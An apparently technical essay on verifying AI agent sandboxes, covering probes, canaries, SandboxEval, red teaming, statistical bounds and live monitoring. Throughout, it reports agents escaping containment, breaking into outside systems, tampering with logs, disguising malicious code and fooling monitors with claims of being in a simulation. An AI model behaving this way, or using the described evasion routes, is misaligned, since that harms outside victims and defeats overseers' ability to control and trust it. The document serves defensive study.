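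*Permission Denied* describes software that runs probes in every new sandbox before the agent starts. Some attempt a forbidden action directly, some try the same action by another route, such as through a child process, and some confirm that permitted actions still work. If a required probe fails, the software discards the sandbox, builds another and doesn't count the failure against the agent. It also deletes the probes' temporary files so the agent finds no trace of them. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure servers, also uses live probes to check isolation.

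### A test table for the repair job

Each row below pairs a permitted action with a probe. The last row assumes a limit of 200 processes.

| Part of the boundary | Permitted action that must succeed | Probe that the sandbox must refuse | Record that each must leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Create and delete an empty file in `/work/project` | Create an empty file in the home folder | Kernel record: the path and result of both attempts |
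| Reading files | Read a library in `/usr/lib` | Read a planted file of invented text in the home folder | Kernel record: the path and result of both attempts |
| Child processes | Have `make` start a script that writes in the project | Have the script start a background process that tries to write in the home folder after `make` has ended | Kernel record: the whole chain of processes and the tool call that began it |
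| Network | Download a small package from the mirror | Look up the name of a test server that the operator owns, then try to contact it by its numerical address | Proxy log: the download. Name server and firewall logs: the refusals. Test server log: nothing |
| Credentials | Download a package with the run's key | Try to upload an empty package with the same key | Proxy log: both requests and their results. Mirror log: the download, under the run's key |
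| Limits | Run the project's normal build to the end | Start 201 idle processes, and separately leave one running past the time limit | Kernel record: the build and the refused process. Watchdog log: the time at which it stopped the run |

The probes have to be harmless even if the sandbox lets them through, so the planted file contains invented text, the test server belongs to the operator, and the 201 processes do nothing.

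When two controls cover the same action, a refusal shows only that at least one of them works. The proxy should block the upload before it reaches the mirror, so this probe doesn't test whether the key is read-only. To test that, the operator has to bypass the proxy and send the same upload directly to the mirror.

Testing the permitted actions shows whether the agent can do its job. *Permission Denied* replayed the official solution to each of 89 benchmark tasks under its strictest policy. The solution still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for 32, but the researchers found a different solution that the policy allowed. The remaining seven tasks were impossible. The strict policy reduced agents' success rate from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 that didn't. Replaying a known solution can therefore show whether a boundary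 will obstruct a task before any agent attempts it. The repair job has no known solution, but the operator can at least run the existing build and tests inside the sandbox. This is worth the few minutes it takes, given what OpenAI's agents did when they faced impossible tasks.

### Reading the four outcomes

Every probe has two results, one from the sandbox and one from the log.

| | Recorded | Unrecorded |
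|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | The control and the recorder both worked for this probe | The action failed, but the log might also miss an agent's failed attempts |
| **Allowed** | The boundary has a gap, and the log can help show whether earlier runs used it | The boundary has a gap, and the log can't show whether earlier runs used it |

The run should start only if every probe was blocked and logged. If a probe got through and left no record, earlier runs in the same environment are also in doubt, because their logs would look the same whether or not an agent had used the gap.

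If a probe fails without leaving a record, the recorder may sit after Landlock and miss whatever Landlock refuses, or the probe may never have reached the control because of a typo or a test server that was down. The error message often helps to tell these causes apart. In the sandbox from *Permission Denied*, a request for a forbidden website gets a "403" error from the proxy, while a connection that tries to bypass the proxy fails immediately.

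A forbidden action may also fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which agents made 90 requests to export protected records, and all 90 failed. Every request had gone to an address that didn't exist, so the failures were little evidence that the defences worked. The paired permitted action helps catch some of these mistakes. If the test download fails too, the network may be down.

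A permitted action that succeeds without leaving a record is also a reason to delay the run, since the recorder is missing ordinary events.

### SandboxEval and the Dyff platform

Operators can take some of their probes from *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025), which provides 51 test cases for environments that run code written by language models. Each is a short Python program that imitates something malicious code might do. Nineteen look for information, such as environment variables, running processes and the contents of folders. Seventeen try to change files and their permissions. Eight try to communicate with the outside, for example by looking up a domain name, fetching a web page or sending an email. Seven try dangerous operations, such as filling the disk, gaining administrator privileges and shutting the system down.

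Rabin and colleagues applied the suite to Dyff, their own institute's open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in a container under gVisor, as an ordinary user and with limits on time and resources. A Kubernetes network policy blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that the platform needs.

The testers worked on the assumption that Dyff might be badly misconfigured. They ran the information tests directly because those only read data. For the file tests, they checked what the program had permission to do instead of doing it. They replaced the riskier communication tests and dangerous operations with harmless stand-ins. For instance, instead of trying to fill the disk, they tested whether a program could write random bytes into arbitrary folders, since a program that can do this may also be able to fill the disk.

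The most useful finding came from one of the simplest tests, listing the environment variables. The list included keys and internet addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. The code could write only in `/tmp` and in `/proc`, where Linux presents information about running processes. It couldn't open the administrator's home folder or change who owned a file. All eight communication tests and the dangerous operations failed, as they should. On an unprotected research laptop, every communication test succeeded, as did the test that shut the machine down.

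SandboxEval counts a test as "denied" if the program hits a permission error or doesn't return the expected result, so a broken test would look like a working defence. The communication tests worked on the laptop, so their failure on Dyff probably reflects Dyff's controls rather than broken tests.

Operators have to interpret SandboxEval's results themselves. For example, the suite reports both the time zone and a key as "accessed", although many programs need the time zone and few need a key. It also doesn't check whether the platform recorded any of the attempts. As Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out, it tests the properties of one environment, not the design of the underlying sandbox engine.

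The communication tests also check only for direct ways out. Dyff's policy leaves a few internal addresses open, and none of the 51 tests checks what the services there could do on the code's behalf. OpenAI's platform would also have passed a test of direct connections, even though agents could get out through the package service. A fixed list of tests can't include flaws that nobody has found. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their suite doesn't cover every kind of attack and that they tried it on only one platform.

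### Passing tests on an unsafe sandbox

A later project shows how much a longer list can still miss. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes seven versions of a program that runs coding agents in containers. AI agents built the program, and separate AI agents attacked each version.

| Version | Its own scripted tests passed | Serious weaknesses demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
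| 1 | 52 of 52 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 of 60 | 4 |
| 3 | 98 of 98 | 1 |
| 4–6 | All (134, 159 and 191) | 0 |
| 7 | 200 of 200 | 0 |

All nine weaknesses came from what the host shared with the container: resource limits, the server that ran the model, and steps in which the host handled files that the agent had written. None broke the container's own isolation. The repair job's table can miss weaknesses of the last kind because all of its probes run during the job. It needs more rows for what the host does with the project afterwards, such as copying it, installing it or cleaning up.

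The attackers found no serious or moderate weakness in the final version. This is better evidence than the 200 passed tests, but it is limited because Nguyen left kernel flaws out of scope and AI agents did both the building and the checking.

### Canaries

A probe tests a control before the run, while a canary stays in place during it. A canary is a planted file, credential or address with no legitimate use, so any contact with it suggests that the agent has crossed the boundary. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues) credits it to Cliff Stoll, who used bogus classified documents to catch hackers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The paper describes a good decoy as believable, attractive, easy to find and sure to raise an alarm. By its definition, someone comparing a perfectly believable decoy with a genuine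 document could only guess which was real, and would be right half the time.

The repair job could use three:

- **A file:** an invented private key in a folder that the agent can read but the build never uses. A file that the sandbox already protects adds less, because the refused read should be in the log anyway.
- **A credential:** an invented cloud key that raises an alarm when anyone tries to log in with it.
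- **An address:** an otherwise unused server on the internal network, which no program has a reason to contact.

The project folder is a bad place for a canary file, because search commands, code generators and backup programs may read everything in it. An attempt to log in with a planted key is a stronger signal than a read of the file that contains it, since a program that scans a folder doesn't try the keys it finds. To check the placement, the operator can run the normal build and tests without the agent and move any canary that raises an alarm. The operator should then set off each canary on purpose, confirm that the alarm arrives, and reset it.

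Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, keep canaries away from normal work in a different way. Their system stores the real credentials where only the agent's tools use them and puts the canaries in the text that the model reads. They also estimate the chance of catching an agent that leaks one visible credential chosen at random:

```
chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)
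```

Here k is the number of canaries, m is the number of real credentials the agent can see, and β is the chance that the alarm misses a leaked canary. With one real key, three canaries and a 10% miss rate, the chance of detecting a leak is 3/4 × 0.9, or 67.5%. If the operator keeps every real key outside the sandbox, m is zero and the chance of detection rises to 90%.

The formula fails if the agent doesn't choose at random. For example, the agent could avoid the canaries if a settings file showed which key the database accepts. The canaries may also look fake. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes a generator of fake credentials and estimates that automatic scanners would flag 39.1% of those made from standard templates, compared with 13% of those tailored to the organisation.

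Ghifiardi tested canaries on agents attacking a mock records service. In the first study, the service had several decoys and one real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent went straight to the page, took the key and exported the records in six requests. It never touched a decoy, so no canary raised an alert.

In the second study, Ghifiardi replaced the real key on the page with a canary key. The agent used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions and exported nothing in any of them. But it also exported nothing in 20 sessions where the page was missing, so removing the real key prevented the theft, and the canary added an alarm. Ghifiardi used small models in the experiments and told the agent in the second study where to look, so these rates may not apply to stronger agents or less obvious bait.

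An untriggered canary therefore doesn't prove that the agent stayed inside the boundary. The agent may have crossed it somewhere else, recognised the bait or never encountered the bait. A triggered canary isn't conclusive either. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key in its prompt but fetched the debugging page anyway and used the canary key it found there.

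### When to repeat the tests

Any change to the system can make test results out of date. The US standard NIST SP 800-53, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, calls for checking that the affected controls still work after each change. A new container image may bring different programs, environment variables or a different default user, so every test in the table needs to be rerun. Nguyen's software detects such changes automatically and starts a run only if eight stored fingerprints, covering the image, code, settings and model files, still match.

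Fingerprints of local files don't detect changes to a service that someone else maintains, so the operator has to repeat the network and credential tests whenever the mirror changes, and every test in the table when a new vendor takes over the environment. The tests also need to cover permitted actions. Kubernetes (2021) describes a tool that checks which containers can actually communicate under a given policy. The tool exposed a bug in one network plugin, which kept blocking legitimate traffic even after the tester had deleted every policy.

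Repeating the old attack after a repair isn't enough, because another flaw may give the same access, as happened with OpenAI's rebuilt package service. A better test is to check whether code in the sandbox can use any of the repaired service's functions to make the service contact a server the operator has chosen. This could still miss an unknown flaw, so a service that has just failed needs a fresh search for weaknesses before runs resume.

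A new model is a reason to test again even if the sandbox has not changed, because it may find gaps that its predecessor missed. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, saturated a public benchmark that measures whether models can get out of containers, introduced in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI plans to make much of this testing continuous. Its August report describes automated probers that will regularly check whether controls work, and "deception-based tripwires", which serve the same purpose as canaries. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments, including their supporting services and configuration. Its existing security teams are making the first assessments, and OpenAI wants agents to take over more of this work and do it continuously.

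The plan doesn't set how often the probers will run, which could matter a lot. Looking up an outside name is one of SandboxEval's eight communication tests, so even a basic prober should have found September's name-server gap before an agent did.

### Adversarial testing

Probes check for failures the operator thought of. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, skilled people or agents look for failures the operator missed. The testers should not be the people who built the sandbox, because they are likely to overlook the same flaws they overlooked when designing it. If the tester is an agent, the sandbox under test needs a second boundary around it, because the agent's job is to defeat the first. The operator and testers should also agree in writing which systems the testers may touch and when they must stop. Reaching a planted file is enough to show that the boundary failed, so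 testers don't need to open a real one.

The test report should identify the sandbox's exact version and configuration, the account and tools the testers started with, how long they worked and what they left out. For each weakness, it should state the possible harm and whether the logs recorded the attempt. It should also include failed attempts, because "no weakness found" means little unless readers know what the testers tried and for how long.

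Testers should add a permanent probe for each confirmed weakness, so that a later change can't reopen it unnoticed. If the flaw is in another company's product, they should report the details privately to the maker. OpenAI reported the first administrator-level flaw in its package service to the maker, JFrog, on 6 July, the day before it resumed testing.

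## What a clean record proves

Suppose every probe for the repair job gives the right result, the agent works for 25 minutes, and nobody finds a crossing in the records. The operator would like to conclude that no crossing occurred. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The operator stated the whole boundary.
2. Every effect that matters passed an observation point.
3. The record is complete, and nobody has altered it.
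4. Whoever reviews the record recognises a crossing in it.

The conclusion follows if all four conditions hold, because any crossing would have left an entry that the reviewer would have noticed. But if even one fails, a crossing can leave a record that looks like a good run. No operator can be certain that any of the conditions holds, though some are much easier to support than others.

### Did the operator state the whole boundary?

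An operator can list only the effects that someone has thought of. If a run's only unwanted effects are ones the boundary omits, a reviewer who checks the run against that boundary will correctly call it clean. AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions, for instance, all satisfied a network condition that set no limits.

Loose wording has the same result. In simulated exercises run by Anthropic, one way models got around an explicit prohibition was to reason that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A reviewer with only the word "attack" to go on might agree. A rule that permits downloads from one mirror and nothing else is much harder to reinterpret.

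An allowlist supports this premise best, because anything the operator forgot about counts as a crossing. But an allowlist can't limit what a permitted service does next, so the premise is fairly safe for the repair job's files and weaker for its package mirror.

### Did every effect pass an observation point?

An agent's action may take a route that nobody thought to monitor. In OpenAI's September training run, the web proxy blocked the agent's request to a chatbot, but the agent reached one through DNS lookups. The proxy's log alone would have shown only the blocked request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI's monitoring system did raise an alert, so at least one other observation point covered the DNS route.

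Some effects happen on machines the operator can't observe. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, a recorder in the sandbox could have captured the upload, but not what the package did on the 15 outside machines that ran it. The victims' monitoring is a poor substitute. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

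Closing a route is better than watching it, because the operator has far fewer routes to record if the sandbox's only network link leads to the proxy. For routes that must stay open, the operator can use two observation points that are unlikely to fail together, such as the kernel's record and the mirror's log. Anthropic acknowledges that before July it had relied largely on a single layer, the test environment's configuration. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else alerted the company while the tests were running.

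### Is the record complete and unaltered?

A lost entry looks the same as an action that never happened, so nobody can tell from a record alone whether it is complete. Gaps occur even when everyone cooperates. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident noted in their second report that their data was incomplete. According to METR (2026), OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

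A review can also miss whole runs. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found the transcript only in August, while assembling material for METR. Until then, nobody had checked that run for a boundary crossing, so it had not been counted as one.

Agents may also interfere with the record. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their cheating. In the exercise that AISI disclosed, somebody challenged an agent's code on GitHub, and the agent edited its earlier public activity there to look harmless.

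Numbering entries and keeping them in a separate store protects against accidental loss and later alteration. An independent second record can also expose entries that were false from the start, like the tool output in some of OpenAI's transcripts. For a batch of runs, the operator should check the harness's list of runs started against the reviewers' list of runs examined.

### Would the reviewer recognise a crossing?

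Large test programmes produce more transcripts than people can read, so language models do much of the reviewing. An agent's written reasoning can mislead these models. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's repeated claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. After researchers removed the agent's reasoning and left the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

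The monitor would probably have missed the incident with the internal research model if the agent had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that some had dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

A fixed rule that compares the kernel's record with W, R and N ignores the agent's reasons, so the agent's arguments can't change the result. But if W, R and N allow something they shouldn't, the rule allows it too, so operators also need reviewers who can use judgment. Operators can measure how good those reviewers are by planting records of known crossings among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers report.

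After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence for a review on this scale, but four known cases are a small test, and the result doesn't rule out milder incidents. The first scan would also have missed any boundary crossing that left no visible sign of internet access.

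### How many clean runs are enough?

Even if all four premises hold, a single clean run says little about how often crossings happen. Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of a crossing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the crossing rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
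p ≈ 3/n                         (since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

For 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 batches of 300 runs would be clean. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 clean runs are too few to show that.

This assumes that the review catches every crossing. If it catches only a fraction *r* of the runs that contain one, a run raises an alarm with probability *rp*, and the same steps give

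```
p ≈ 3/(rn)
```

With *r* = 0.5, the bound from 300 clean runs doubles to 2%. The table gives approximate bounds for other cases.

| Clean runs | Review catches all crossings | Review catches half | Review catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% | No useful bound |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

*r* can also include the other three premises. It is then the product of four shares: the share of crossings that the stated boundary covers, the share of those that pass an observation point, the share of those that remain in the record, and the share of those that the reviewer recognises. If each share is 90%, *r* is about 0.66 and the bound from 300 runs rises to about 1.5%.

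In practice *r* is an estimate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted crossings, the best estimate is 0.5, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.3, which would raise the bound to 3.3%. *r* may also differ between kinds of crossing. If the reviewer never recognises a certain kind, *r* is zero for that kind, and no number of clean runs gives a bound on it. Some planted crossings therefore need to come with a persuasive excuse, or the operator will overestimate *r* for cases like the PyPI incident.

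It is also easy to overstate *n*, which should include only runs that somebody reviewed. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. An operator who reviews 30 of 300 runs, chosen at random, has a bound of 10%, not 1%. Runs that share an environment also share its flaws, so their outcomes may not be independent. In the extreme case where runs come in groups of ten and every run in a group has the same outcome, 300 runs count as only 30 independent ones.

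### AISI's 10 runs in 122

When some runs do contain crossings, an operator can calculate an interval for the rate. The Wilson interval is a common choice. If *x* of *n* runs contain a crossing, *q* = *x*/*n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

```
q + z²/(2n)  ±  z × √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²) )
──────────────────────────────────────────────
                  1 + z²/n
```

A simpler textbook formula, *q* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), gives a margin of zero when no run contains a crossing, which is plainly wrong for a small sample. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Applied to AISI's figures, it gives these results:

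| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |

The overall figure of 8.2% is only an illustration, because it averages very different models. It lies below the whole interval for Mythos 5. The five models with no recorded crossings had fewer than nine runs each on average, and nine clean runs on their own are compatible with a crossing rate of up to about 28%. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few runs.)

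The runs also differed in ways that affected the agents' behaviour. In some, a faulty prompt ruled out the route the designers had intended. The runs weren't independent either, since agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. The formula treats the 122 runs as separate draws from one population, so the interval is probably too narrow. AISI also can't be sure that its review found every case.

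Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000, a very different rate from AISI's even though both involved Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained it. A crossing rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, task and setting, and can differ greatly if any of these changes.

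### From past runs to future ones

An operator who concludes that no crossing will occur because none has occurred is also assuming that future models, tasks and settings resemble those tested. Even if they do, a low rate can produce many crossings. A 1% bound allows up to 1,000 in the next 100,000 runs.

AI companies work on that scale. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that they run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one adversarial test where Claude Opus 5.5 could solve the task only by escaping its sandbox, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would contain about 3,000 attempts.

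Results for one kind of task may not carry over to another. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding jobs that they could complete only by probing or breaking a sandbox, and recorded escape attempts by Mythos 5.1 in 0% of runs. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, the same model took at least one severely harmful action in 33% of runs. A team that had tested only the coding jobs would have seen an almost perfect record and wrongly expected similar behavior in the capture-the-flag exercise.

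A change in training can matter just as much. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs (interval roughly 26% to 52%). The width of that interval suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 6%.

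Tests may not reveal such a change in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

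The setting is the hardest of the three to reproduce, because a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing is real. In every capture-the-flag run where a model caused severe harm, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. Anthropic therefore can't tell how often these models would cause severe harm to real targets. Its automated tester also tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates.

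Ordinary use can be an equally poor guide to how an agent will behave under attack. Rashidi describes the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, where entrants had to get past an agent's security boundary during a common task, using something they controlled, such as a web page or code repository. Entrants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A developer could have used any of these agents for months without an incident and still been exposed.

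The most capable models may be the least similar to the tested ones. Mills (November 2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests.

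This report is hard to use as a measurement. The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't give the number of tests, the failure rate or which controls failed. Its description could fit both a model that ignored its instructions and one that broke out of a virtual machine. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, there are many sources, the two companies don't dispute the claim in the replies Mills quotes, and unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face attack.

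The report is therefore weak evidence about any particular sandbox, but it is a good reason not to apply a released model's clean record to its successor. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote cover stories to mislead the monitors. If so, *r* will tend to fall as models improve, at least for reviewers who rely on that reasoning. A team would then need more clean runs to support the same bound.

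### What a proof would add

Clean runs are evidence about the behaviour that occurred in them. A formal proof can cover behaviour that nobody has seen yet. For an enforcement mechanism, it would establish a statement such as

```
for every program p and every action a:
    if p carries out a, then the policy allows a
```

A proof that the sandbox contains every program covers anything a future model might write, so the operator no longer has to assume that future models will resemble past ones. It also shows that the rate of boundary crossings is zero rather than just small, which matters to anyone planning a million runs. But both results hold only if the proof's assumptions are true.

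One assumption is that the kernel enforces the sandbox's rules correctly. Someone could prove mathematically that Landlock's decision rule never allows an access that any set of rules in force forbids. To apply that proof to a real machine, they would also have to prove that the Linux code follows the decision rule and that no flaw elsewhere in the kernel lets a program bypass it. Engineers have proved comparable properties of small kernels such as seL4, but Linux is thousands of times larger.

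A proof about software also normally assumes that the processor keeps each program's memory separate and carries out instructions as its manual describes. The Meltdown flaw, disclosed in 2018, let programs on many processors read the kernel's memory without permission. Correct kernel code would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the processor.

The remaining assumption is that the policy matches what the operator intended. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers surveyed depends on the policy author being honest, and that none of the papers addresses mistakes in writing the policy. Such a mistake can make a correct proof useless. In early July, someone might have correctly proved that OpenAI's containers could connect only to the package service and a few other internal systems. The agents would still have reached Hugging Face through the package service.

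Some systems come closer to a proof without providing one. Rashidi describes FORGE, which writes its policy in a logic language called Datalog and enforces it with a reference monitor. Such a policy is easier to analyse than instructions in a prompt because a program can work out what the rules permit, although it can't identify what the author forgot to forbid. Another system, the Open Agent Passport, checks each tool call before it runs. In its developers' tests, a strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. That result is statistical, so its strength depends on the number of attempts. The developers also assume that nobody has compromised the enforcement software.

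For the repair job, the operator can't prove that Linux is correct but can rely on less of it. If the operator removes a network link or keeps a key off the machine, the argument that the agent stayed inside the boundary becomes short enough for a person to check. A microVM helps in a similar way, because the argument no longer depends on most of the host's kernel. None of these measures tests whether the policy is right.

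## Detecting and stopping a crossing during a run

A reviewer who finds a crossing after the run can't undo the harm. To limit the harm, somebody has to notice the crossing and stop the agent during the run.

Prevention blocks a forbidden action, detection reveals one that got through, and containment limits what the agent can do next. Operators need all three because prevention sometimes fails. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. She proposes building models that aren't inclined to cheat, but until such models exist, her argument also supports detection and containment.

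After a crossing, an agent stays free for the sum of three delays:

```
time free = (crossing → alert)
          + (alert → correct diagnosis)
          + (diagnosis → shutdown)
```

A diagnosis is correct when responders understand what the agent did well enough to know what they have to shut down.

### How long each organisation took

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing to alert | About a day in June, 11 days in July | Up to three days | About three months, with no live alert |
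| Alert to correct diagnosis | 23 days from the June alert | Less than an hour | One day |
| Diagnosis to shutdown | Test runs: stopping began before the full diagnosis. Last version of the model: nine days | Less than an hour | The runs had already ended |
| Longest delay | Diagnosis | Alert | Alert |

At OpenAI, agents took administrator control of the package service on 26 June. The next day, a security tool detected a scan for open ports across the research network and raised an alert. According to OpenAI, responders traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym, which were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The alert was prompt and the responders' account of the behaviour was largely accurate, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

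It continued for another week, until the service went down. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and plugins that could run commands, and recognised an administrator-level compromise. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the June responders had identified it, and another internal team had seen agents using it and reaching the internet in late May. This information had not reached the people who decided to restart the tests. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), IANS Research asks why OpenAI still lacked sufficient monitoring after it learned that agents had reached the internet.

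The security tool finally exposed the attack at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when it flagged unusual requests involving the package service's credentials. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping runs at 17:37, agents read the 956 stored secrets, broke out of a container onto the machine beneath it and created a new administrator account. Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding some of its credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

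Detection failed for the 11 days between 8 and 19 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during that time. But OpenAI had already received an alert on 27 June. If responders had understood then what the agents' behaviour meant, they could have stopped the runs two weeks before the break-in.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity, and it found malicious code the agent had submitted on GitHub. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

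By then the activity had been going on since 25 July. In the most serious run, whose timeline Willison reproduces, a member of the public had already warned on GitHub that the code was malware, and the agent had denied it. AISI was also somewhat lucky, because it had no monitoring designed to follow the test itself. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the Tor traffic triggered the alert.

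Anthropic had no live alert. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, which could protect only future victims. The next day it identified three incidents, the earliest from April. A fourth incident, which Anthropic dates to January, took about seven months to surface.

### Turning records into decisions

A live monitor reads records as they arrive and lets the run continue, blocks an action, calls a person or stops the run. A fixed rule is enough for a clear crossing, because no one needs to interpret the event. For example, the monitor can stop the run immediately if the repair agent's processes open a connection to anything other than the proxy that leads to the mirror.

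Anomaly detection compares activity with what is normal for the system, so it can catch behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for. General security monitoring of this sort detected the port sweep, the odd credential requests and the Tor traffic. The drawback is that it flags unusual activity without identifying the cause. An agent in a hacking test does unusual things constantly, so it is easy to explain an alert away, as happened in June.

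Some actions are ambiguous even with a complete record. Uploading code to GitHub may be the agent's job or an attack, depending on the task. Here a monitor can use a language model to read the context. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a layered system for this, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes its main steps:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, flag anything suspicious. OpenAI accepts false alarms here in order to miss less.
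2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent examines the wider context. It can look up what the test was for, read earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
4. If the evidence suggests that somebody may need to intervene, the system alerts a person.

The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. If the probes miss 10% of crossings, this sample includes only a twentieth of those, so it is more useful for estimating how many crossings the probes miss than for catching them.

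For training runs of its most advanced models, OpenAI uses the reviewer directly, without running the probes first. The reviewer checks each run at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can do a lot in one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

All of these reviews happen after the agent has acted. Anthropic built a classifier that checks tool calls before the harness runs them. If it flags an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm, but a false alarm ends a legitimate run.

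Some evidence suggests that live review works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors. September's DNS incident is stronger evidence because the monitor caught it during a live run. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

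### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand sounds accurate. Suppose it had checked the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, six of which contained break-ins. Assume each run had 100 actions, each of the six bad runs had ten forbidden actions, and the monitor caught every forbidden action.

```
actions checked     = 141,006 × 100          ≈ 14.1 million
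false alerts        = 14.1 million × 0.001   ≈ 14,100
correct alerts      = 6 × 10                 = 60
share of alerts
that are correct    = 60 / (60 + 14,100)     ≈ 0.4%
```

Reviewing the false alerts at ten minutes each would take about 2,350 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Only about one alert in 236 would be correct, so a tired reviewer would soon start dismissing alerts.

Letting the monitor stop runs by itself creates another problem. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run of *n* actions is

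```
1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ
```

That is about 10% for 100 actions and 63% for 1,000. Most long, well-behaved runs would end early.

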